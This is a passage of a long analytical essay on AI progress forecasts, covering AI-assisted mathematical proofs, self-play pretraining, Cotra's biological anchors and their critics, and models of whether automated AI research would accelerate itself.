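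It's less clear whether the models created representations of any importance. The Yang–Mills proof seems to have completed an existing programme. In a March interview, the mathematician Terence Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. If he was right, Alpöge's proof contains one or the other, but nobody has yet explained what it is or how much of it came from Claude.

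The origin of the first Navier–Stokes proof is also in dispute. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on the problem with AI tools, including OpenAI's, and Buckmaster told NPR he believed OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release. The company says it considers it unlikely that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out.

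A good test of a new representation is whether other people can use it. The colouring argument easily passes this test because it solves many other tiling problems. Mathematicians had not yet found anything as reusable in the proofs of 2026, although they had only had weeks to study the later ones.

### Training without human data

The text that language models learn from is one of the largest human contributions on Roitblat's list. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, tested how much a model can learn without it. The team, mainly from Tel Aviv University and Stanford, trained two Transformers that started with random parameters. One, the generator, writes short programs in a minimal programming language that can in principle express any computation. The other, the learner, learns to predict each next byte of the programs' output.

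The generator needs a reward, and Clune had left open what it should be. The team first considered rewarding sequences that the learner found hard to predict, but random bytes are always hard to predict and the learner gains nothing from them. They instead rewarded sequences that would change the learner in the same direction as its recent training. Suppose the learner has two parameters, and recent training has moved them by (3, 0). A sequence that would move them by (2, 0) scores 3 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 6. A random sequence that would move them by (0, 2) scores 0. A sequence that the learner has already mastered also scores 0, because it would not move them. The actual reward also rescales each parameter as AdamW does, and "recent" means the second half of training so far.

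With more computation, the learner became steadily better at predicting real text, images, speech, music and DNA, although it had never trained on any of them. A learner trained on randomly chosen programs improved much more slowly. The generator wrote its first program for a Fibonacci-type sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, by round 512. Random choice would have taken more than 53,000 rounds on average. The learner could also pick up addition from examples in its input, and began to give correct sums after about eight of them.

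People still chose the programming language, the architecture and the reward, which the team selected after trying several in small experiments. The team also used real web text and DNA to choose the learning rate and other settings. The parameters were never updated on real data, but choosing settings this way gave the system some indirect information about that data. The models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so the trend may not continue in large ones.

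The team compared self-play with training on sequences from artificial grammars, which people designed with nested phrases like those of human languages. The grammars gave better results on text and code, while self-play gave better results on images, music and speech. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) trains a model entirely on invented languages, with a new one for every sequence, but people designed the families of equations that generate them. In both cases, people supply a short procedure for generating data instead of a huge collection of text.

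Cowsik and colleagues don't expect self-play to replace real data. They distinguish patterns common to many kinds of data, such as repetition and nesting, from facts about a particular world. Computation can generate the patterns, but a model can't learn the capital of France from programs written by another model that has never encountered that fact.

Even the general patterns may not be worth the computation when text is available. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) examines earlier methods that train models on synthetic data before text. These methods helped when the synthetic stage was added to training on a small amount of text. When total computation was fixed, training on text alone did at least as well in every setting, even when the model was trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens.

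### Who supplied what

The table compares four of the systems described earlier. For AlphaEvolve, it covers the search for ways to play games with hidden cards. The agents in the table are those of Auto-Research Arena.

| | AutoML-Zero (2020) | DiscoRL (2025) | AlphaEvolve (2026) | Arena's agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | People | People | People | People, who set nine targets |
| Search space | People: programs made from 65 simple operations | People: a neural rule that sets targets for an agent's outputs | People chose three functions; the model could write any code in them | People supplied a starting program and limits; agents could rewrite the training code |
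| Evaluator | People: accuracy on new examples | People: game scores, used through a meta-gradient | People: exploitability after 1,000 rounds | People: prediction error and use of resources |
| Training tasks | People chose the data; software made many small tasks from it | People: up to 103 existing environments | People: four small games | People: one text-prediction task |
| Final selection | Software ranked programs; people cleaned up and tuned the best | The outer loop shaped the rule; people decided when to freeze it | Software ranked programs; people simplified the winner | Agents chose what to keep; people ran the longer tests |

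The biggest change since 2020 is in how machines explore the search space. AutoML-Zero made random edits, while language models now write whole algorithms and research agents also choose which experiment to run next. Lehman objected that the search space DiscoRL's designers chose ruled out very different ideas. That objection applies less to a system that can write any program. People now influence the search more through the published work in a language model's training data than through an explicit list of operations.

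The rows for the problem and the evaluator have hardly changed. Machines have started to produce training tasks, as in the Tel Aviv and Stanford study and in GREMLIN's random games, but people wrote the reward for the study and the filter for GREMLIN. People also do most of the checking of whether a winning algorithm is useful beyond the test that selected it, as they did when they simplified AlphaEvolve's program and trained the Arena winners for a full hour.

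The entry "people" can stand for very different amounts of work. Lean's developers wrote one proof checker that works in almost any branch of mathematics, so the human work per theorem may become very small. Nobody has a comparable checker for whether a research question is worth asking or whether an experiment answers it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested often misjudged their own evidence.

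## Forecasts from the cost of repeating evolution's search, 2020 to 2026

Clune's best example of an automatic search that worked was evolution, which produced human brains without a designer. Brains can learn almost anything, so evolution found a general learning algorithm, and it did this by keeping whatever random variations survived and reproduced. Some forecasters have used this history to estimate how much computation it would take to find such an algorithm automatically. A computer that could do as much computation as evolution did should be able to repeat the search, and a better method would need less, so evolution's total would be an upper bound.

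### The evolution anchor

The best-known estimate comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train "transformative AI", by which she meant AI that would raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. She made six comparisons with biology, and the evolution anchor gives the highest estimate.

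It multiplies the time evolution took by the rate at which nervous systems were computing. Animals with neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Most animals in that time had tiny nervous systems, so Cotra based the rate on nematodes, a group of small worms. About 10²¹ of them are alive at any moment, and she assumed that each performs about 10,000 operations a second:

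10²¹ worms × 10⁴ FLOP per second = 10²⁵ FLOP per second

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Leaving out larger animals makes relatively little difference to the total. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ operations a second each would perform 7 × 10²⁴ operations a second, slightly fewer than the worms, and there were no people for nearly all of evolution. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor* checked the total against the energy available to animals, obtaining upper bounds of 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP from food and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP from the energy used by brains. These are close to Cotra's figure, given how rough the inputs are.

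For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest published estimate for a model of 2025. Some runs in 2026 have probably used more, but laboratories rarely publish the figures. DiscoRL's search for Disco103 ran for 60 hours on 2,048 third-generation TPU cores, each of which can perform at most about 6 × 10¹³ operations a second, so it used no more than

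2,048 × 216,000 seconds × 6 × 10¹³ ≈ 3 × 10²² FLOP.

The evolution anchor is therefore 14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) larger than the computation used to train Grok 4, and more than 18 larger than that used in DiscoRL's search. At 10²⁵ operations a second, evolution would match Grok 4's training in 50 seconds and DiscoRL's search in about three thousandths of a second.

### The cheaper anchors

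The lifetime anchor is based only on the learning one person does. A brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, uses 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because artificial networks need far more data than people do, and partly because babies may start with useful knowledge from evolution. She still gave this anchor little weight, because companies could already have afforded training runs of roughly this size, and she thought they would have done them if the result were transformative AI.

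The genome anchor comes closest to a search for a learning algorithm. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, far too little to list the strength of every connection in a brain. Evolution searched over these short descriptions, and each brain learned the rest. The anchor assumes that researchers could do the same with 750 million parameters, in a model that uses 10¹⁶ operations for each second of experience. Each trial would have to last years, because a learner can't be judged until it has had time to learn. If trials average about five years, Cotra's estimate of 3 × 10³³ FLOP corresponds to roughly two billion trials.

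Her main evidence against the genome anchor was the weak record of meta-learning. Mice have genomes about the same size as ours but much smaller brains. By the anchor's reasoning, training that cost a little over $2 million could have produced a system with a mouse-sized genome that could learn a new video game in an hour, but nobody had built one. DiscoRL has since found a good learning rule with about a tenth of the computation that training would have used, but a standard Atari experiment still gives each agent the equivalent of at least 900 hours of play.

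The other three anchors assume a network that performs about ten times as many operations a second as the brain and is built and trained like the networks of 2020. They differ in the effective horizon, which is how much experience is needed to tell whether a change to the model's behaviour helped. A horizon of seconds might be enough to learn to write plausible text, while learning to master new skills might require months or years.

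| Anchor | Median estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸, after allowing for runs already affordable | 5% |
| Network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Network, horizon of hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Network, horizon of months to years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | no estimate | 10% |

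The weights are Cotra's judgements. She thought someone could defend a weight of 25% for the last row but not 50%, since computers had already learned to recognise objects with far less computation than evolution had used. For that row she assumed transformative AI would not arrive this century. Combined with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, the anchors gave a median date of about 2050.

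### Why the gap is hard to convert into years

Dividing the gap of 14 orders of magnitude by a growth rate gives a rough estimate of how long it would take to close. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, gives two growth rates for "effective" computation, which combines more computation with better algorithms. Cotra's forecast implied about 3.6× a year, while Epoch AI's figures for recent years give 10.7×. The gap would close in 26 years at the first rate and 14 at the second.

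Neither answer is reliable. Part of the growth comes from companies spending more on each run, which can't continue for 14 orders of magnitude. The algorithmic part is based on language models trained by gradient descent, and nobody has measured a similar trend for searches that imitate evolution. Cotra assumed that better algorithms could eventually reduce the evolution anchor by at most five orders of magnitude, which would leave nine for hardware and spending. Generations must also run in sequence, so the search might take too long even with enough processors to supply 10⁴¹ FLOP.

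The comparison with DiscoRL is even harder to convert into a forecast. Its rules improved with more training environments, but no experiment shows how general a rule would become with a thousand times the computation, let alone 10¹⁸ times. The search might exhaust the better rules in its search space long before reaching that scale. A different search space might also contain a general learning algorithm that takes far less computation to find.

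For these reasons the anchors are more useful as limits than as predictions. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, defended them on this basis in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. But an upper limit is useful only if the computation required can't exceed it, and critics have disputed that too.

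### What evolution wasted and what it got for free

Evolution is an inefficient way to look for intelligence because it selects for reproduction. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that a cleverer animal may need more food or take longer to mature, and that an animal that will probably die young has little time to benefit from learning. Much of selection went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. An engineer could avoid much of this waste by testing for intelligence directly and gradually making the tests harder.

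Shulman and Bostrom also estimated the computation required, based on about 10²⁵ neurons in the world over a billion years. Running the simulation in one year would require between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending mostly on how detailed the model of each neuron has to be. Over the year, that is 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP, a range that includes Cotra's later figure. They thought a more efficient search might reduce this requirement by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but found no good basis for choosing among these.

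Human design can account for reductions of this size. In a purely random search, each correct yes/no decision by a designer halves the number of candidates left to try, so forty correct decisions reduce it by a factor of 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. The reduction is smaller when the search already avoids many bad candidates, as evolution partly does. Still, a person who supplies neurons, gradients and memory has provided much of what evolution had to find. The computation used by the remaining search therefore doesn't measure how hard it is to automate the whole discovery.

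The evolution anchor counts the computation done by animals' nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. Animals evolved among real oceans, forests and predators, which a computer would have to simulate. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues that 10⁴¹ FLOP is therefore not a safe upper bound. Today's training environments are mostly text or simple games, which take little compute to run, but an environment rich enough to make general intelligence useful might take much more compute than the learners inside it.

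Shulman and Bostrom had considered this objection and doubted that the best environment would be a close copy of nature. A physically exact simulation would require an infeasible amount of computation, but abstract problems might select for reasoning much more efficiently. Robots would not need a simulation, but they would have to learn in real time, so repeating important steps of evolution might take millions of years. The gains that LPG and DiscoRL made from richer environments show how much the environment matters, but all of those environments were far simpler than a forest, so the results do not settle how closely the best one would resemble nature.

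### Was Earth lucky?

A deeper problem with treating evolution as an existence proof is that the evolution of intelligence on Earth may not be evidence of how often intelligence evolves. Even if it evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, anyone who wondered how common it was would be living on one of those planets. Shulman and Bostrom show that whether Earth's case counts as evidence depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence.

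They explain it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if tails, a thousand. You wake up and learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in the first ten rooms, and if tails, the chance was one in a hundred. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails.

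The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence that more people exist. Before you see your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning the number cancels this out, so heads and tails are equally likely.

The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, since more people like us would then exist. Even evidence favouring the opposite view by a factor of a trillion trillion would not overturn this preference. Many people find this suspicious, because the conclusion hardly depends on facts about biology. Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence favours neither view, so we have to look at the details of evolution on Earth.

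The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses separately evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also became intelligent independently of our line. Our existence didn't require any of this, so it is evidence that evolution could reach that level of intelligence without extraordinary luck.

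This evidence leaves two gaps. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and the step that produced neurons might have been extremely unlikely. No other lineage has reached human intelligence, so the step from crow-level to human-level intelligence might also have been very unlikely, although the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the record rules out many, but not all, of the ways intelligence could be hard to evolve. If human-level intelligence evolves on one planet in a million, reliably repeating evolution would take about 10⁴⁷ FLOP instead of 10⁴¹.

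### Writing the algorithm instead of searching for it

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, rejected the comparison for a different reason in 2021. He expected that people would write AGI's learning algorithm, as they had written temporal-difference learning and convolutional networks, and that training would fill in the knowledge. He compared the genome to a learner's source code. The genome holds less than a gigabyte, while an adult's cortex has over 100 trillion connections, so nearly all of what a person knows must be learned during life.

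Byrnes's main reason was that an outer loop gets very little information when the inner loop is slow. An early AGI might need weeks or months to develop common sense, and each candidate would have to run that long before the outer loop could evaluate it. If each trial takes a month and answers one yes/no question, answering 100 questions takes over eight years. Running candidates in parallel saves time but costs more. He thought programmers would examine each result and fix the algorithm themselves, leaving the outer loop to tune a few settings.

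One critic answered that Co-Reyes and colleagues had already used evolution to rediscover temporal-difference learning. Byrnes calculated that the loss function their search had chosen contained at most 104 bits of information. That is enough to pick one candidate out of 2¹⁰⁴, or about 2 × 10³¹, but it is less than a single line of text can hold. He guessed that to run the result, he would first have to write thousands of lines of ordinary code for the parts that people had supplied. Co-Reyes and colleagues had also made sure that their search language could express the known answer.

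Byrnes thought a few more such searches might even be enough to reach AGI. He doubted only that they could do most of the design and produce a learner whose basic principles nobody understood. He added that a neural network that had to learn tree search or sorting from scratch would run it using matrix multiplications, perhaps orders of magnitude more slowly than a program written for the purpose.

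DiscoRL is a partial counterexample. Its rule is a neural network that people can't simply read, and the meta-gradient adjusts all of the network's parameters after a short window of learning, so the outer loop gets far more than one bit per lifetime. But people still designed the space it searched. The method works because a few updates in a video game are enough to show whether the rule is helping, so it may not work for a skill that takes months to appear.

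Other readers disagreed with Byrnes about what people would have to design and what training could find. GPT-3 could answer questions about an article it had never seen before. Nobody programmed that ability, so gradient descent had arguably already found a learning algorithm inside the network. Byrnes replied that GPT-3 could not keep building on what it read, because its context window (the text it can take into account at once) was limited. That limit has since grown from about 2,000 tokens to a million or more in some models, which weakens his reply, although a model's parameters normally still don't change as it reads. The reader who gave the article example agreed that progress in meta-learning had been disappointing, but took this as a reason to raise the estimate of the computation needed, perhaps from 10²⁸ operations to 10³³, rather than to rule the approach out.

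Later in 2021, in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes considered what would follow if human intelligence depended on a learning algorithm that people could understand but had not yet discovered. He thought there was at least a 25% chance that, once someone understood the algorithm, industrial systems would be less than ten years away and a full training run would cost under $10 million. Cotra had argued that companies would already have done anything so cheap, but Byrnes answered that they could not use an algorithm nobody had discovered.

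He also thought that a computer might need less computation than the brain, since it could run the algorithm without simulating neurons. For instance, one line of code for a sine wave might replace thirty neurons that produce a regular rhythm. Grok 4's training used about 500 times the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime, so in this scenario the missing part is an idea. The ten years start only when someone has that idea, and estimates of computation can't predict when that will happen.

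### What became of the anchors

Cotra later moved away from the view that AI would need to repeat evolution's discovery. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and brought her median forward to about 2040. She had expected long and expensive training mainly because she thought such an AI would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. She now thought that a system could start by speeding up AI research, which has plenty of code to learn from, and then help to develop efficient learning later.

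She also gave more weight to simply scaling up language models, and corrected an estimate of computing costs that had been nearly ten times too high. These changes shortened her forecast even though the search for learning algorithms had gone no better than she expected. She had still seen little evidence that meta-learning could produce efficient learners without much computation.

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's largest error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress. She had assumed improvements of about 30% a year, based mainly on image recognition, while Epoch AI later estimated about 200% a year for language models. When a 2025 review put Epoch AI's numbers into a related model by Tom Davidson, the model's median forecast moved from 2043 to about 2030.

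A rough calculation shows how much the date depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Algorithmic gains of 3× a year from 2020 to 2025 make Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP worth about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. The anchor with a horizon of hours to days is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, about 250,000 times higher. Growth of 10.7× a year closes that gap in a little over five years, around 2030. If algorithms improve by only 30% a year and everything else stays the same, the date is about 2036. Earlier sections gave reasons to doubt any single rate, including how strongly measured gains depend on model scale, so the agreement with 2030 is weaker support than it looks.

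The evolution anchor has very little effect on any of these dates. The retrospective notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's estimates. It still defends the general approach of comparing available computation with an estimated requirement, and attributes the wrong date mostly to one badly chosen input.

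Newer forecasts tend to start from what AI systems can already do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses three measures in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026): the length of the tasks that AI can complete, how much it speeds up programming, and AI companies' revenue. The group found that all three gave similar dates for the automation of coding. None of them requires an estimate of how much computation a brain or its evolution has used.

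## Forecasts from the automation of AI research, 2023 to 2026

The AI Futures Project can base its forecast dates on present systems because those systems already do part of the work of AI research. If AI speeds up the research that improves it, each advance could make the next one come sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that this process would cause an "intelligence explosion". People still do some of the research, so forecasters have to estimate how much the human part will slow down the rest.

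### Researchers that improve themselves

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research but nobody added computer chips. All progress would then have to come from software, which includes architectures, training methods, data and scaffolds.

In their toy model, one automated researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers contain enough ideas to halve the computation a researcher needs, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. The researchers find the easiest ideas first, so the next doubling takes more papers. The table compares a case where each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last with one where it takes 1.5 times as many.

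| Doubling | Researchers at work | Papers needed (×3) | Months | Papers needed (×1.5) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

In the first case, progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. In the second, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so the times never add up to more than eight months, however many doublings there are. Real software would reach some physical limit and stop doubling. The dividing line between the two cases is where the number of papers needed doubles each time, which exactly cancels the doubling of the workforce and keeps the pace constant.

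Eth and Davidson describe the balance with a single number, r, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. They count any improvement as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. One doubling of software therefore requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Since the workforce has doubled in the meantime, each doubling takes

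2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. This is 1.35 for r = 0.7, exactly 1 for r = 1, and 0.63 for r = 3.

If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. With r = 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the whole series adds up to less than three months. Even with r = 0.7, five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, take only about ten months. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to the yearly improvement of leading systems when they wrote, including gains from new chips. A value of r below 1 therefore rules out a runaway process but still allows rapid progress in the first year.

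### Estimating r

Past research gives some idea of r, because the definition doesn't depend on who does the work. One can divide the rate at which software improved by the rate at which research effort grew. Eth and Davidson collected these estimates, of which the first five come from Epoch AI:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
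| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure, 4, is the roughest. It is the 28% annual improvement of the median class of algorithm on large problems, divided by the roughly 7% annual growth in the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates. Image recognition is more relevant to present AI, but Epoch AI measured research effort in that field by counting the people who published on it, which ignores any change in their ability. It also measured the compute needed to train a system, whereas the toy model depends on the compute needed to run one.

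Eth and Davidson thought these figures left out some gains from later training and scaffolds, which might raise r by up to a factor of two, and gains from entirely new capabilities, which might double it again. Their best guess for r was between about 1 and 4. Both corrections are judgements, and without them several estimates are close enough to 1 that either outcome is plausible.

The main objection is that experiments need computing power. All of these improvements happened while computers were also getting faster and more numerous, so more computation may explain some of the progress that seems to come from research effort. If the supply of chips stops growing, a million automated researchers may spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

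Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments. They add that automated researchers could catch mistakes before a run begins, stop a run as soon as the result is clear, and work more on methods that need little computation. Automated researchers could also test ideas on small models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation.

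That last reply is weaker than it looks because OpenAI predicted how one method would behave at a larger size, which is easier than predicting which of many new methods will be best. The work of Gundlach and colleagues and the hour-long runs in Auto-Research Arena suggest that small or short tests can be a poor guide to larger runs.

To allow for fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson reduced their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes 1, the value above which progress accelerates. They gave a 30% to 60% chance that progress would accelerate if AI could do all AI research, the supply of chips stayed constant, and neither governments nor companies deliberately slowed things down. In practice, companies would keep buying chips, which makes acceleration more likely than under these conditions.

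Training takes time as well. If the first new model takes two months to train and each later one takes three quarters as long as the last, training them all takes at most 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months, however many there are. If each takes nine tenths as long, the limit is 20 months. Shortening the runs uses up some of the gains in efficiency, but it could reduce this obstacle to a delay.

### When part of the work stays at human speed

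The model starts after AI has taken over every research task. Before then, people still do part of the work, and a simple formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose a share s of the work continues at human speed and AI does the rest k times faster. A project that used to take one year now takes s + (1 − s)/k years, so the overall speed-up is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. With s = 0.3 and k = 50, the project takes 0.3 + 0.014 = 0.314 years, a speed-up of about 3.2. Making the AI another ten times faster raises the speed-up only to 3.3. The last column below assumes that AGI would have taken another 20 years of research at the old pace. All the inputs are illustrations, not estimates.

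| Share at human speed | Speed-up with k = 50 | Limit for very fast AI | Years to AGI with k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 10.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 0.05 | 14.5 | 20 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 50 | none | 0.4 |

Most of the disagreement about dates could therefore come from the last few tasks that people do. Eth and Davidson use the same arithmetic when they point out that once AI handles 95% of tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining 5%, which then gets 20 times as much effort. This helps if more people can speed up those tasks, but not if the work consists of waiting for an experiment to finish.

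To justify a value for s, a laboratory would have to record how long each part of complete research projects takes, including waiting, checking and deciding what to try next. Counting the share of tasks that AI performs isn't enough, because one slow decision can hold up a hundred fast tasks. To justify a value for k, the laboratory would have to time the automated tasks and include the time people spend repairing bad output. It would also have to measure s again as AI improves, since AI may be able to do tasks next year that only people can do now.

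In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may automate AI research but doubts that general superintelligence would soon follow. He argues that a system can't become good at solving problems without a supply of them, which only slow and expensive contact with the real world provides. If Reed is right, getting these problems will stay slow even as AI gets better at programming. The self-play study by Cowsik and colleagues is some evidence against the strongest version of this claim, but only for general patterns. Many human skills also depend on facts about the world.

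### Waiting for an idea

The missing human contribution could also be a discovery that nobody has made yet. More speed doesn't help much if everyone is working quickly on the wrong method. In the simplest model, the discovery has the same chance p of arriving each year, and the median wait is

ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p)

years. A 5% chance gives a median of about 14 years and a 25% chance gives 2.4. The spread is also very different. After ten years, the discovery would still be missing 60% of the time in the first case and 6% of the time in the second. These percentages are again only illustrations.

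A forecaster could try to justify a figure by counting how often discoveries of similar importance, such as backpropagation and the Transformer, occurred in the past. The result would depend heavily on which discoveries were counted, and the past rate may not apply now that the field employs far more people than it did for most of its history. The forecaster would also need a reason to think that one discovery is enough. If two are necessary and work on the second can't begin until the first is finished, a 25% yearly chance for each gives an average wait of eight years instead of four.

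Each year without a discovery is evidence that the yearly chance of one is lower. Someone who at first thinks a yearly chance of 5% is as likely as one of 25% should, after five years without a discovery, put about 77% on the lower figure, because five such years are over three times as likely under it (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, compared with 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24). This is difficult to apply to AI because nobody has agreed on what the missing discovery would look like or how to recognise it.

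The two kinds of delay can also interact. If AI makes the search for ideas 3.2 times as fast, the 14-year wait falls to a little over four years. That speedup requires AI to help find new ideas, not just test variations on old ones. Agents have so far been much better at testing variations, as the failed papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study showed.

### What the forecasters assume

The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027* shows how a share of research that stays slow can limit overall progress. In March 2027 of the scenario, a company has fully automated programming, with a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed. Its algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold because other parts of the research hold it back, which corresponds to an s of about a quarter in the formula. In its 2026 forecasts, the group likewise first estimates when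 programming will be automated and then how soon the rest of research would follow.

OpenAI has set a target instead of publishing a probability. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI reports strong progress towards a model that can advance research on deep learning and alignment by March 2028. With such a model, people could still choose the questions and approve the expensive experiments, so the target doesn't imply a value for s, and meeting it would not by itself amount to AGI.

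Survey results depend a great deal on such definitions. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The full automation of every occupation sounds very similar, but it did not reach a 50% chance until 2116. The 69-year gap makes it hard to treat either date as a considered estimate. The survey also came before most of the research agents described earlier.

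Other researchers expect progress to depend on new ideas. Yann LeCun, who developed some of the first convolutional networks, has argued for years that larger language models won't reach human-level intelligence and that machines need a different way to learn how the world works. Roitblat also thinks AGI needs inventions nobody has made. Their view fits the waiting-time model, but neither estimates the yearly chance of such a discovery, so their view is compatible with AGI in three years or in fifty.

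### How strong is the loop?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research while people are still part of it. Most of the nine authors are economists. They looked for the point of "self-sustaining acceleration", at which AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in the number of people or chips. Two of them explained in a July note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that they avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback and others only for a fully autonomous process.

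Their test multiplies three quantities, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1:

- how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort
- how much a more capable AI adds to research effort
- how much better algorithms add to the AI's capability.

The first is close to Eth and Davidson's r. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the resources going into research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built from many benchmarks. On that scale, algorithms that are 1% more efficient add about 0.065 points. If each extra point raises research productivity by a proportion x, the condition is

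1 × x × 6.5 > 1,

so x has to be more than 0.154, or about 15%. From what engineers report about their own productivity, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared.

At 9%, a one-point improvement makes research 9% more productive, which eventually makes algorithms 9% more efficient and adds 6.5 × 0.09 = 0.59 points. That gain leads to another 0.34 points, then 0.20, and the total, including the original point, approaches 2.4. AI multiplies the value of each improvement, but the successive gains shrink toward zero. At 15.4%, each point leads to another full point, and the process continues without outside help.

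The conclusion depends on some very uncertain inputs. If algorithms improve by 10× a year, as Ho guessed for all stages of training together, and the other inputs stay the same, the first quantity rises to ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. The threshold could also be higher, because research effort may be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computation devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough, and they think the 9% figure has been rising.

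Even a loop above the threshold might not stay there. Suppose training depends on two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process almost free cuts the total cost by about half, and then progress stops until someone improves the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster. But a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. A better architecture might keep yielding gains for years, though it is expensive to test.

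Even a strong feedback loop could be narrow, making AI much better at the tasks that improve algorithms without improving it as quickly at law, management or laboratory science. AI research would then accelerate, but this would bring AGI closer only to the extent that the gains carried over to other fields.

### Signs that it is not closing

The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026). He calculates that the loop would have to become about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply a factor of only 1.7 (15% divided by 9%). This gap is further evidence that the available data can settle little.

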